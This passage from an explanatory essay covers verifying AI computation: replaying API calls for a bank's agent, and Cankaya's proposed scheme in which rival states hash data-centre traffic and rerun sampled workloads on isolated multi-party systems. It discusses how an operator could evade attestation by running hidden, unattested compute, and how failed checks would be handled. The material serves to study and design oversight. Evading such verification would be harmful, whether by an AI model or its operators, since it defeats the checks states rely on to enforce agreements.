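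The verdict also depends on whom the bank suspects. Grigor and colleagues assume that the company behind the API is honest and that the agent's host may not be. Then a notarised connection is probably the better choice for new calls, while replay remains useful for old calls that nobody notarised. The verdict is therefore sound for someone building a new agent on a closed service they trust.

### Checking AI computing between rival states

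A bank can decide to trust NVIDIA. A government may not be willing to trust a chip that a rival's companies designed, especially if the rival also has physical control of it. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives replay a central role in a possible agreement between states such as the US and China. One state operates a data centre, and the other wants to check that it runs only permitted models for permitted purposes:

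1. Simple devices on the network cables hash all the traffic entering and leaving the monitored servers. The verifying state receives only the hashes.
2. The operating state keeps the traffic itself, along with the details that someone would need to repeat the computations.
3. Later, the verifying state picks some of the hashes at random. The operating state has to enter the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers inside its own data centre.
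4. The group has at least three separate systems. The operating state trusts one, the verifying state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each checks the data against the hashes and runs the declared model again.
5. The systems compare their verdicts, and only a minimal result leaves the building.

Replay does not require a processor that both states trust. Physical isolation and guards provide the secrecy that an enclave otherwise would, and the only parts both sides must be able to inspect are simple ones, such as the glass splitters that copy an optical signal.

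Each state still needs fast AI chips for the reruns, and those are too complex to secure fully. Cankaya therefore has a small trusted device send the input to the fast chip but withhold the claimed output, so that a compromised chip can't copy it. The same precaution would help with Zhou's replay service.

Gloria Z is more hopeful about TEEs, because companies already have commercial reasons to build attested AI services and a treaty could use them. The main obstacle, in Gloria Z's view, is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. Attestation also covers one deployment, and the host could run a second, unattested one on the same machine, which matters more to a state than to a bank. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, a hidden 1 percent could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days. Replaying declared work wouldn't reveal such hidden work either.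 Cankaya's network devices are meant to, since they hash all traffic, declared or not.

A failed check between states is also harder to handle than one between a bank and its supplier. If the operating state can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different output, the state may have made a false declaration or done work other than what it claimed, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but that excusing every anomaly would weaken the deterrent. The two states would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate failed checks, and the draft doesn't specify a procedure.

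Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling. At two million checks a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would still lead to two investigations between rival governments daily.
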